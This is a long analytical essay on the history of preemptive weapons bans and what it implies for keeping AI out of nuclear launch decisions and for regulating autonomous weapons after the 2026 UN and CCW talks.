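The history in the CNAS study suggests that better wording would not have saved the ban. Before Ypres, Germany had fired 3,000 projectiles filled with a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914, and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions the following January. Neither attack had any effect, and in the second the cold turned the gas to liquid. A few months after Ypres, the British released chlorine from canisters at Loos, and soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited.

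The ban's drafters failed to foresee the canisters, but the more serious problem was that nobody knew how effective gas would be. By the spring of 1915 all sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and gas looked as if it might do so. By 1939 armies knew that it achieved little against soldiers with masks. It had killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead.

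The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. The main powers largely obeyed it on the battlefields of the Second World War, even though several had stored tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They held back partly because they feared retaliation, and Japan did use gas against China, which had none. This history weakens the case for banning weapons early, because the ban that states adopted before they had any experience of gas warfare failed, while states mostly obeyed the later one.

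States made a different mistake with submarines. Russia proposed banning them in 1899, when many delegates thought that their short range would limit them to defending coasts and that they would mainly help countries too poor for a large navy. The conference voted the proposal down. States instead held submarines to the ordinary rule that a warship must get a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. Submarines could not do this without exposing themselves to attack.

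Poor forecasting can explain why the rules that states wrote before 1914 failed, but not why the treaties of 1930 and 1936 did. Those treaties repeated the requirement and explicitly applied it to submarines after everyone had seen how submarines fought. According to Crootof's study of weapons bans, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), nearly all the major naval powers accepted the 1936 protocol, but every state with submarines except Japan violated it to some degree in the Second World War.

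The delegates of 1899 banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they did not know what aircraft would be able to do. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the ban lapsed before aircraft mattered in war. When states renewed it in 1907, aeroplanes had already flown. Crootof thinks more states might have ratified the new version if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar nature."

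Her point about the balloon ban exposes a dilemma. A narrow rule may miss the next invention, as the gas declaration missed canisters, but under a broad one, states must give up inventions whose value they cannot yet judge. The other air rule of 1907, which banned bombing undefended towns, was also open to dispute. In 1939 Germany claimed it could legally bomb Warsaw because the city had defences.

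### What a ban has to predict

This dilemma did not arise for the Seabed Treaty, because it bans states from placing any nuclear weapon on the ocean floor, including designs that did not exist in 1971.

Closing a place also requires a forecast, but of how useful the place will be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the Seabed Treaty because they thought the United States might one day want nuclear weapons on the seabed. If they had been right, the country would have lost one of several places to put its missiles. A bad forecast about a technology can do more damage, because the ban may then have a gap or include a rule that soldiers cannot follow without losing.

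CNAS concludes that preemptive bans on technologies work better when they describe what a weapon is for, as Protocol IV does, and leave out technical details that may change. But the reasons for a ban can also go out of date. In an earlier Just Security article, Dunlap noted that the ICRC had justified the laser ban partly on the grounds that blinded soldiers could not recover and no device could replace sight. He argued that medical progress was already undermining this reasoning.

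Governments that wait for better information about a weapon tend to lose influence over it as they learn more. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) observes that it becomes much harder to influence how people use a technology once it is cheap and widely available.

### Were the bans on biological and environmental weapons preemptive?

Lamberth and Scharre also count the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 as preemptive bans on technologies. Both conventions define what they forbid by its purpose, and it is doubtful that either was preemptive.

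Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* argues that states generally ban weapons only after seeing the harm they do, with the blinding-laser protocol as the major exception. In its account, the Biological Weapons Convention follows the general rule. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later had programmes of their own. The convention was preemptive only in the sense that no major army regularly used these weapons. The United States had already renounced its programme after concluding that the weapons had limited military value, which was easier than giving up a weapon it had not tested.

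The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows states to keep microbes and toxins for medical, defensive and other peaceful purposes, but not for weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers organisms that nobody had engineered in 1972, so the drafters didn't have to predict them. But a banned purpose is hard to detect, and the convention doesn't provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union took advantage of the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification. While joining the convention, it was building a new, highly secret biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 2001, major powers blocked an attempt to add verification.

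CNAS still rates the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions." States have rarely used biological weapons, so that rating is fair for use, but it is generous for possession, which the convention mainly forbids, because the Soviet Union ignored that ban for about two decades. Crootof calls the convention's success debatable.

The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile use of techniques that change the environment, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe." CNAS traces the convention to American concern in the early 1970s about what future technology might allow. But the United States had already tried to use weather as a weapon. From 1967 to 1972 its air force secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos, to prolong the rainy season and make the roads impassable.

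The convention was therefore preemptive only for more ambitious techniques that no army had mastered, such as steering hurricanes, because rainmaking had already been used in war. It may not cover all rainmaking, because a brief downpour over one valley could fall below the threshold. This convention has no inspectors either, which matters because, as the American operation shows, people under a seeded cloud see only rain. CNAS counts the convention as a success because armed forces have not developed such weapons. But nobody has shown that armed forces could control a storm well enough to win a battle with it, so states may have had little reason to develop them.

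### What the historical counts can show

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion about weapons bans, so several researchers have studied many cases together. The CNAS study ends with a table of 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre first compiled it for his doctoral thesis. The table covers known attempts rather than a random sample, and it includes failures and a few cases of restraint without any agreement. CNAS counts an attempt as successful if states showed restraint in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon.

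All five entries for closed areas count as successes: Antarctica, the Moon, weapons of mass destruction in space, nuclear weapons on the seabed, and the regional nuclear-free zones. Six entries failed outright, and each of them concerned a weapon or the way armies used it:

- the medieval ban on crossbows
- the 1899 ban on gas projectiles
- the 1907 rule on bombing undefended cities
- the attempts to ban submarines
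- the later rules on how submarines could attack
- the 1980 rules on land mines

The difference is striking, but it does not prove that closing a place makes a ban succeed. States may have agreed to close those places because they had little use for them, and if so, they might have stayed away without a treaty. Success is defined here by whether states held back, not why, so the definition cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

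The ratings also depend on the rater's judgement and on when the rating was made. CNAS rates the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as successful in limiting their use on the battlefield, but Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, points out that many colonial powers claimed the ban applied only to wars among European nations. In 2022, CNAS rated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as generally successful. Since then, several eastern European countries have moved to leave it or considered leaving, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*.

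Crootof used fewer cases to ask what makes a ban succeed, by which she means that states enact it and that it limits use of the weapon. She drew eight factors from nine commonly cited examples. A ban is more likely to succeed if:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- the weapon is inherently indiscriminate
- the weapon is not very effective
- armies can achieve the same aim by other means
- the ban is clear and narrow
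- earlier rules cover the same weapon or a similar one
- the public and campaign groups are concerned
- enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon

She found that most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to achieve a particular result.

None of Crootof's nine cases involves closing a place. Nine cases are too few to show how much each of her eight factors matters, and she does not try to weigh them. The last factor, commitment by the important states, also comes close to restating the outcome, because a ban with that commitment has already overcome most of its difficulties. Her list is therefore much more useful as a set of questions to ask about a proposed technology ban than as a way to predict whether the ban will succeed.

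During a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides. Some have independent verification. Others require states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

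The count shows that governments often sign agreements that nobody is formally responsible for checking. Tefera and colleagues did not compare rates of violation, so the count cannot show whether these agreements work less well. It also leaves out attempts that failed because negotiators could not agree on inspections. States can detect some cheating without formal oversight, for example by watching their rivals by satellite. Tefera and colleagues argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines. But the blinding-laser protocol has lasted without inspections, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019 despite intrusive ones.

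### What successful technology bans share with closed places

The ban on blinding lasers, like the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, left states another way to do the same job. Armies could still use dazzlers, and navies could still carry nuclear missiles in submarines, so governments could accept either treaty without giving up their security. The same was true of the ban on biological weapons, at least for the United States, which had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones.

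The successful bans also have simple rules. CNAS draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can settle on a limit more easily if it is conspicuous and does not depend on degree. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. "No nuclear weapons in orbit" is also a limit of this kind. According to CNAS, bans on taking weapons to new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, succeeded only when they had a clear limit like these and the weapons would have had little military value there. The rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others, collapsed in wartime.

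A simple rule can still have exceptions if they protect what states already rely on. Protocol IV did not ban laser range-finders or laser-guided bombs, just as the space treaty did not ban spy satellites or ballistic missiles. Each ban covered a small part of a much larger military activity, and states could define that part without restricting the rest.

Neither of these treaties requires a state to trust its rivals completely. A government may legally develop a blinding laser and keep it in storage, or build an orbital bomb and leave it on the ground, so it could respond in kind fairly soon if another state broke the ban. This makes the promise weaker but safer to give. The Biological Weapons Convention went further by requiring states to give up the weapons themselves, and the Soviet Union secretly kept them.

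## Could AI be kept out of nuclear launch decisions?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that any of them lets AI decide when to use those weapons. Banning AI from making that decision would require less of governments than the Biological Weapons Convention did, because no state would have to destroy a weapon. But armed forces already use AI to analyse the information that leaders would rely on in a nuclear crisis, so a ban would have to distinguish that analysis from the decision to use the weapons.

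### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. The American system is the best documented. In outline, it has six steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and radars pick up the missile some minutes later.
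2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real, partly by checking whether the different sensors agree.
3. They alert the president, and senior commanders describe the possible responses, most of which planners have prepared in advance.
4. The president decides whether to launch, and which response to use.
5. The president confirms his or her identity with a code, and the military sends a coded order to the crews.
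6. The crews check that the order is authentic and launch.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. After the first three steps, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

In the first three steps, AI would detect or advise. It could classify a signal as a missile, estimate how likely an attack was, or draw up a list of targets. It would make the decision only if it replaced the president in the fourth step, or if it could start the fifth without an order.

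American forces already use AI for analysis. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data, according to Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from the quotation which steps use AI. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that algorithms could soon offer a president nuclear and non-nuclear response options during an attack.

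### Perimeter

The best-known automated launch system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand," is older than modern AI. It entered service in the mid-1980s, when Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered a response. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who worked on it, so some details are uncertain.

In their account, the leadership could switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version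 without the officers. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true. If he was right, a ban on this kind of automation could increase the pressure to launch early. But the benefit depended on sensors that had never operated in a nuclear war.

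Perimeter would probably comply with a rule that a human must make the final decision, because a launch required the officers in the bunker to act. But they may have had little left to decide. By then the system would have indicated that nuclear weapons had hit their country and that their commanders were probably dead, and the officers would have had few ways to check.

### What the nuclear-armed states have said

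On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The affirmation appeared in each government's own summary of their meeting, not in a treaty. The two leaders did not define human control or arrange a way to check each other's compliance.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised more in a 2022 joint paper, which Kimball quotes. They promised to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that come before a decision, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention. A 2023 American draft declaration on military AI, meant for many countries to join, had similar wording, but the published version does not.

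| State | Position on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| United Kingdom | The joint paper of 2022 | Against |
| France | The joint paper of 2022 | Against |
| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 | Abstained |
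| India | Only civilian political leaders can authorise retaliation (2003 doctrine, which does not mention AI) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | A command authority chaired by the prime minister controls the weapons | Abstained |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | The leader has sole command, but a 2022 law calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system | Against |

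The American statement of 2026 came from the Trump administration, so the basic position did not change with the president. North Korea's law is the clearest exception to the pattern. "Automatic" in that law may mean only that officers would follow a plan the leader had approved in advance, but the law does not rule out a machine launching the weapons.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States may choose to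 tell other governments how they carry this out, as far as their security allows.

The resolution is not binding and does not prohibit AI in NC3. Mexico told the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the text would create no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three states that voted against it. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

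Their reasons had little to do with the principle. Britain, France and the United States said the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how states manage their systems and how much they disclose. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

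Russia raised the most fundamental objections. Its delegate told the First Committee that the subject belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and that the resolution was premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant.

The complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits has some support among states without nuclear weapons. Australia voted for the resolution but said it should have paid more attention to AI's opportunities, including for reducing nuclear risks. Forty-seven states abstained in a separate Assembly vote on a paragraph warning that AI's technical limits, including hallucinations, could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

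Even so, Britain, France and the United States voted against a text that took note of their own promises. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to stop other states from setting expectations for their behaviour. The wording may also have mattered, because a demand for human oversight of whole NC3 systems covers far more than the launch decision, including software that only sorts messages or predicts when a radar will need repairs.

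### The 2026 meetings

States discussed the subject again in April and May 2026, at the Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that proposals to keep humans in control of NC3 had unusually broad support at first. Supporters included Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia called a reference to human control unnecessary, and later drafts left it out. Only Russia had opposed it, according to InDepthNews (2026).

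The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, but AI was not the main reason. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president singled out a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The text on AI would probably have failed with the rest of the document even if Russia had accepted it.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. Their evidence for this is thin, because the only objection they describe is Russia's. That same month, Russia submitted a report to the conference calling the decisive role of humans "an immutable constant." Russia may instead have wanted to avoid a commitment that other states could interpret on its behalf, which would fit what it had told the First Committee.

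The General Assembly had also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the UN by calling for nuclear weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares ante riesgos* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or attended the conference.

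### Where does advice become a decision?

A ban on AI launch decisions would affect few parties, because only the nine nuclear-armed states would have to agree and no company or hospital needs the authority to launch a nuclear missile. Governments that let only people make these decisions would give up the option of using AI, but they would not have to withdraw a system already in use. A ban that also covered advice from AI would affect systems that at least the United States already uses.

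The boundary is harder to set, although Russia's point about defining AI is weaker than it looks, because a treaty could specify what a person must do instead of what a machine may not do. American legislation from 2024 takes this approach by requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. A treaty could similarly forbid any nuclear launch not chosen by a person with the authority to order it. This rule would cover both a neural network and the rejected version of Perimeter, so nobody would have to decide whether either counted as AI.

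Russia's point about human control is stronger. Suppose software reports a 95 percent chance of an attack and recommends one of three responses, and the president approves the recommendation two minutes later. The president has made the decision, so the Biden–Xi statement seems to permit this. Under the 2022 joint paper, it would also matter whether officers had examined the warning or just passed it on. Two governments could accept the same wording and still disagree about how much checking it requires.

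Kimball proposes two limits that are more precise. One is to keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can launch weapons. This would be the closest equivalent to a geographic boundary, because a person would have to carry information between the two systems. The other is to ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or changing them during a war. That would restrict advice as well as decisions, and armed forces that expect to have only minutes to respond would probably resist it.

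The physical gap would also help to define deployment. A state should be in violation once it connects the software to the launch system, even if no one has switched the software on. A ban only on activation would come too late, since a state could build an automatic launch system in peacetime and switch it on in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter.

Other states would have almost no chance of seeing that connection. The Soviet Union flight-tested rockets for its Perimeter system, yet the system became widely known in the West only in the 1990s, years after it entered service. A purely digital connection would be even harder to detect.

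Kimball suggests that the nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Other governments could then question these uses, but a state that had secretly automated its launch decision could omit that from its reports.

### Could a ban hold without verification?

The best reason to think AI could be kept out of launch decisions is that leaders want to make those decisions themselves. A president who lets a machine decide can no longer hold back during a false alarm or use the threat of launch to bargain. Dictators have a further reason to keep control, since they often don't trust even their own generals with this power. Soviet leaders refused to leave the decision entirely to a machine, even though no treaty prohibited it.

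Coe and Vaynman's model of secret arming shows how much this could matter. If other states have no chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds, the condition for a state to keep its word reduces to

*G* ≤ *S* + *k*/λ

As before, *G* is the gain from cheating successfully, *S* the value of the agreement, *k* the cost of cheating and λ the chance of success. With the earlier invented values, the right side is 10 + 1/0.1, or 20, so a state that would gain 20 or less does not need watching. The model fits loosely here, because a state that automates its launch decision gets no new weapons. But if leaders see little or no advantage in automating that decision, the lack of inspections matters much less.

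The advantage may be much larger for a government that fears a disabling first strike. If an enemy could kill the leaders and cut their communications in the first few minutes, a machine that could still retaliate might seem essential. This fear produced Perimeter and could grow, because, as Kimball warns, AI may make missile launchers and submarines easier to find and track. A ban on AI launch decisions would not restrict that tracking, so one of the main reasons for breaking the ban would remain.

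Such a government would also have a reason to keep the machine secret. Announcing it might help deter an attack, but would reveal the violation and could encourage rivals to build their own. The United States has secretly delegated launch authority to people before. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him, and the public did not see the documents until decades later.

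Eisenhower's example also shows that states have alternatives to letting a machine decide. A leader who fears being killed can delegate the decision to an officer, which a ban on machine decisions would allow. British prime ministers write sealed letters with instructions for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Submarines at sea can also wait before retaliating, which reduces the need for a fast automatic response. The blinding-laser ban worked partly because armies had another way to do the same job, and most nuclear-armed states also have other ways to ensure retaliation.

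The alternatives to automated launch are weakest for a state with few weapons and no secure submarines. Its missiles might not survive long enough for a deputy to take over, and a dictator may trust a machine more than a deputy. North Korea is the obvious example. Such a state would be the most tempted to break a ban, so an unverified ban would be least reliable there.

### Officers who defer to the machine

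A state could obey the ban and still let AI effectively make the decision. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. RSIS adds that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's. They may also be less reliable than they seem, because there is little real data on nuclear attacks to train a model on. A system that does well in simulations could fail in a real crisis, and an enemy might have corrupted its training data.

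People have caught false alarms from nuclear warning systems. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles and because he distrusted the new system. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack after training data got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

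In both cases, people had a reason, independent of the computer, to doubt it. AI could remove this safeguard by combining the data from all the sensors into a single picture. Kimball reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that such a picture "may create false confidence". An officer who sees only the combined result has little basis for approving or rejecting it.

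AI could also prevent some false alarms, for example by recognising sunlight reflected from clouds, which caused the 1983 warning. This is a reason not to ban AI from early warning altogether. It would be safer to let officers see the original sensor readings and to keep at least one source of warning that does not pass through the same model. A government could adopt these rules on its own without revealing anything to a rival.

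Even good information is of limited use to a president with only a few minutes to consider it. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. A president who did not have to launch before the enemy's missiles landed could wait for evidence that no model had interpreted, such as whether anything had exploded. But states that expect to lose their missiles or leaders in the first strike would be the most reluctant to give up prompt retaliation.

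## Could autonomous weapons still be banned in advance?

There is no public evidence that any state lets a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but armed forces have let machines pick some conventional targets for decades. A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore come too late to be preemptive. States could still ban in advance the forms that are rare or do not exist yet, but a week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to negotiate any ban.

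### What armed forces already use

The oldest autonomous weapons defend ships and bases. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a sailor's approval, because a person might react too slowly. Like Aegis, it shoots at missiles and aircraft, usually over open water, and the crew can switch it off.

Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. With most of them, an operator watches through a camera and picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals and attacks the radar that sends them, without an operator picking the target.

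In Ukraine, both sides widely use software that locks a drone on to a target the operator has picked, so the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Most definitions would not count such a drone as autonomous, because a person chose the target. Until the summer of 2026, neither side had used machine vision on a large scale for anything beyond this, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

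The investigation concerned a drone that apparently did more. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Inside the drones, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

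Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two of the drones, but not of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its computer, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. So the claims about the hardware are fairly solid, but the claims about the software depend on the Ukrainian experts.

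The drone's choice was also narrow. Operators had sent it to that petrol station, where it looked for propane tanks but failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching them. Russia could say that a person chose the target and left the drone to decide only where to hit it.

There is similar evidence about another Russian drone, the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and the drones used visual markings to coordinate in groups. This analysis also relies on Ukrainian technical work.

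Other reports are weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made drones might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not show that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. Ukraine's former defence minister has said that its forces are testing drones that select targets in Crimea, but nobody has reported deaths from them there.

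No public evidence shows a large drone swarm hunting people without supervision. Even campaigners for a ban say armies have let drones strike independently only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks were a review conference of the CCW, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a new protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft text in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The proposal listed no prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

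Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument." Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

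That vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument does not have to be binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference met informally for the rest of the week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

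China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It also defined these weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other conditions, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once it started. China was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

Over the last night of the conference, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements." At about 2 a.m. it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. Under the final text, states are to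 "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," which may or may not be legally binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement," though she acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. The UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision only postponed the problem for two more years. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down.

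Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was only to formulate elements of a possible instrument. They can now draft the instrument itself. But the campaigners are right that no state has to accept a ban. Even under a stronger mandate to "negotiate", Russia or the United States could still have blocked the finished protocol, and the wording would mainly have made doing so more embarrassing.

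### Three narrower bans

The experts could still draft a ban on some autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed two such bans, one on weapons that target people and one on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A third option is Lamberth and Scharre's ban on all small armed drones, regardless of their software. The three options differ greatly in how well they meet the four tests.

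| Test | Weapons that target people | Unpredictable weapons | All small armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Fairly clear, except for vehicles with people inside | Vague, because predictability is a matter of degree | Exact for size, less so for "armed" |
| Visibility | Poor before an attack, sometimes better from wreckage | Very poor, since even the owner may not know | Good in use, poor for hidden stocks |
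| Presence | Few reported users, but growing military value | Few armies would want one | Armies at war depend on them |
| Deployment | Possibly just a software update | An update, or a move to unfamiliar surroundings | Attaching a warhead |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have a precedent in the 1997 mine ban, which covers mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" but not those meant for vehicles. Such a ban would still allow Phalanx and Harpy, so the navies and air forces that rely on them could keep using them.

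The rule would also allow some deadly weapons. A drone that looks for propane tanks would comply, even though the one in Zaporizhzhia killed three people. Drones that attack trucks are harder to classify, because destroying a truck usually means killing the driver. States would need separate rules for weapons that attack objects, such as a duty to keep those weapons away from civilians.

Checking the rule would be difficult because a drone may need to recognise people in order to avoid them. The same software could steer a drone away from people or towards them, depending on a single instruction. Investigators could read the target categories in the Zaporizhzhia drone only because its makers had left the data unencrypted, and makers could easily encrypt it in future.

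The missing antennas are a more durable clue. A drone with no antenna and no cable cannot have had an operator who approved its target. A treaty could require every armed drone to have one or the other, and wreckage with neither would be evidence of a violation. But a drone with an antenna may still have attacked on its own, so this rule would catch only the most obvious breaches.

The military value of autonomous weapons is growing. Drones have made tanks and armoured carriers largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine, according to a New York Times report cited in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Both armies now mostly send small groups of soldiers forward instead, so more of the targets are people.

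If autonomous weapons were banned, armies could still attack soldiers with drones steered by a person, much as they could still use dazzlers after the ban on blinding lasers. Jamming can stop a radio-controlled drone, but not one that trails a fibre-optic cable, and both sides in Ukraine use these. The cable limits a drone's range, and each drone still needs an operator's attention. Armies would therefore mainly give up the ability to have a few people launch hundreds of autonomous drones at once. Nobody is known to have done this against people, so it is the use of autonomous weapons that could still be banned preemptively.

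States would give up the least by banning **unpredictable weapons**. Commanders have little use for a weapon that might attack their own troops, and China's narrow definition already covers weapons that learn to do things their makers did not expect.

But every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. An artillery shell can land in the wrong place, and image-recognition software can fail in fog or snow if its makers never tested it in those conditions. The Zaporizhzhia drone missed the propane tanks because of a building. Ukraine could cite that as proof that the drone was unpredictable, while Russia could call it an ordinary miss. The treaty would have to set an acceptable error rate and the conditions in which an army must measure it.

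A narrower rule could ban weapons that keep learning after an army activates them. This boundary would be clearer because a model's developers know whether it changes during use, though outsiders would still have to trust them. An army could also comply with the rule while sending its drones a newly trained model every night, which might alter their behaviour as much as learning during use would.

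A ban on all small armed drones would also stop swarms that hunt people. Other states can see a drone's size and payload but not its software, so they could check compliance without examining any code.

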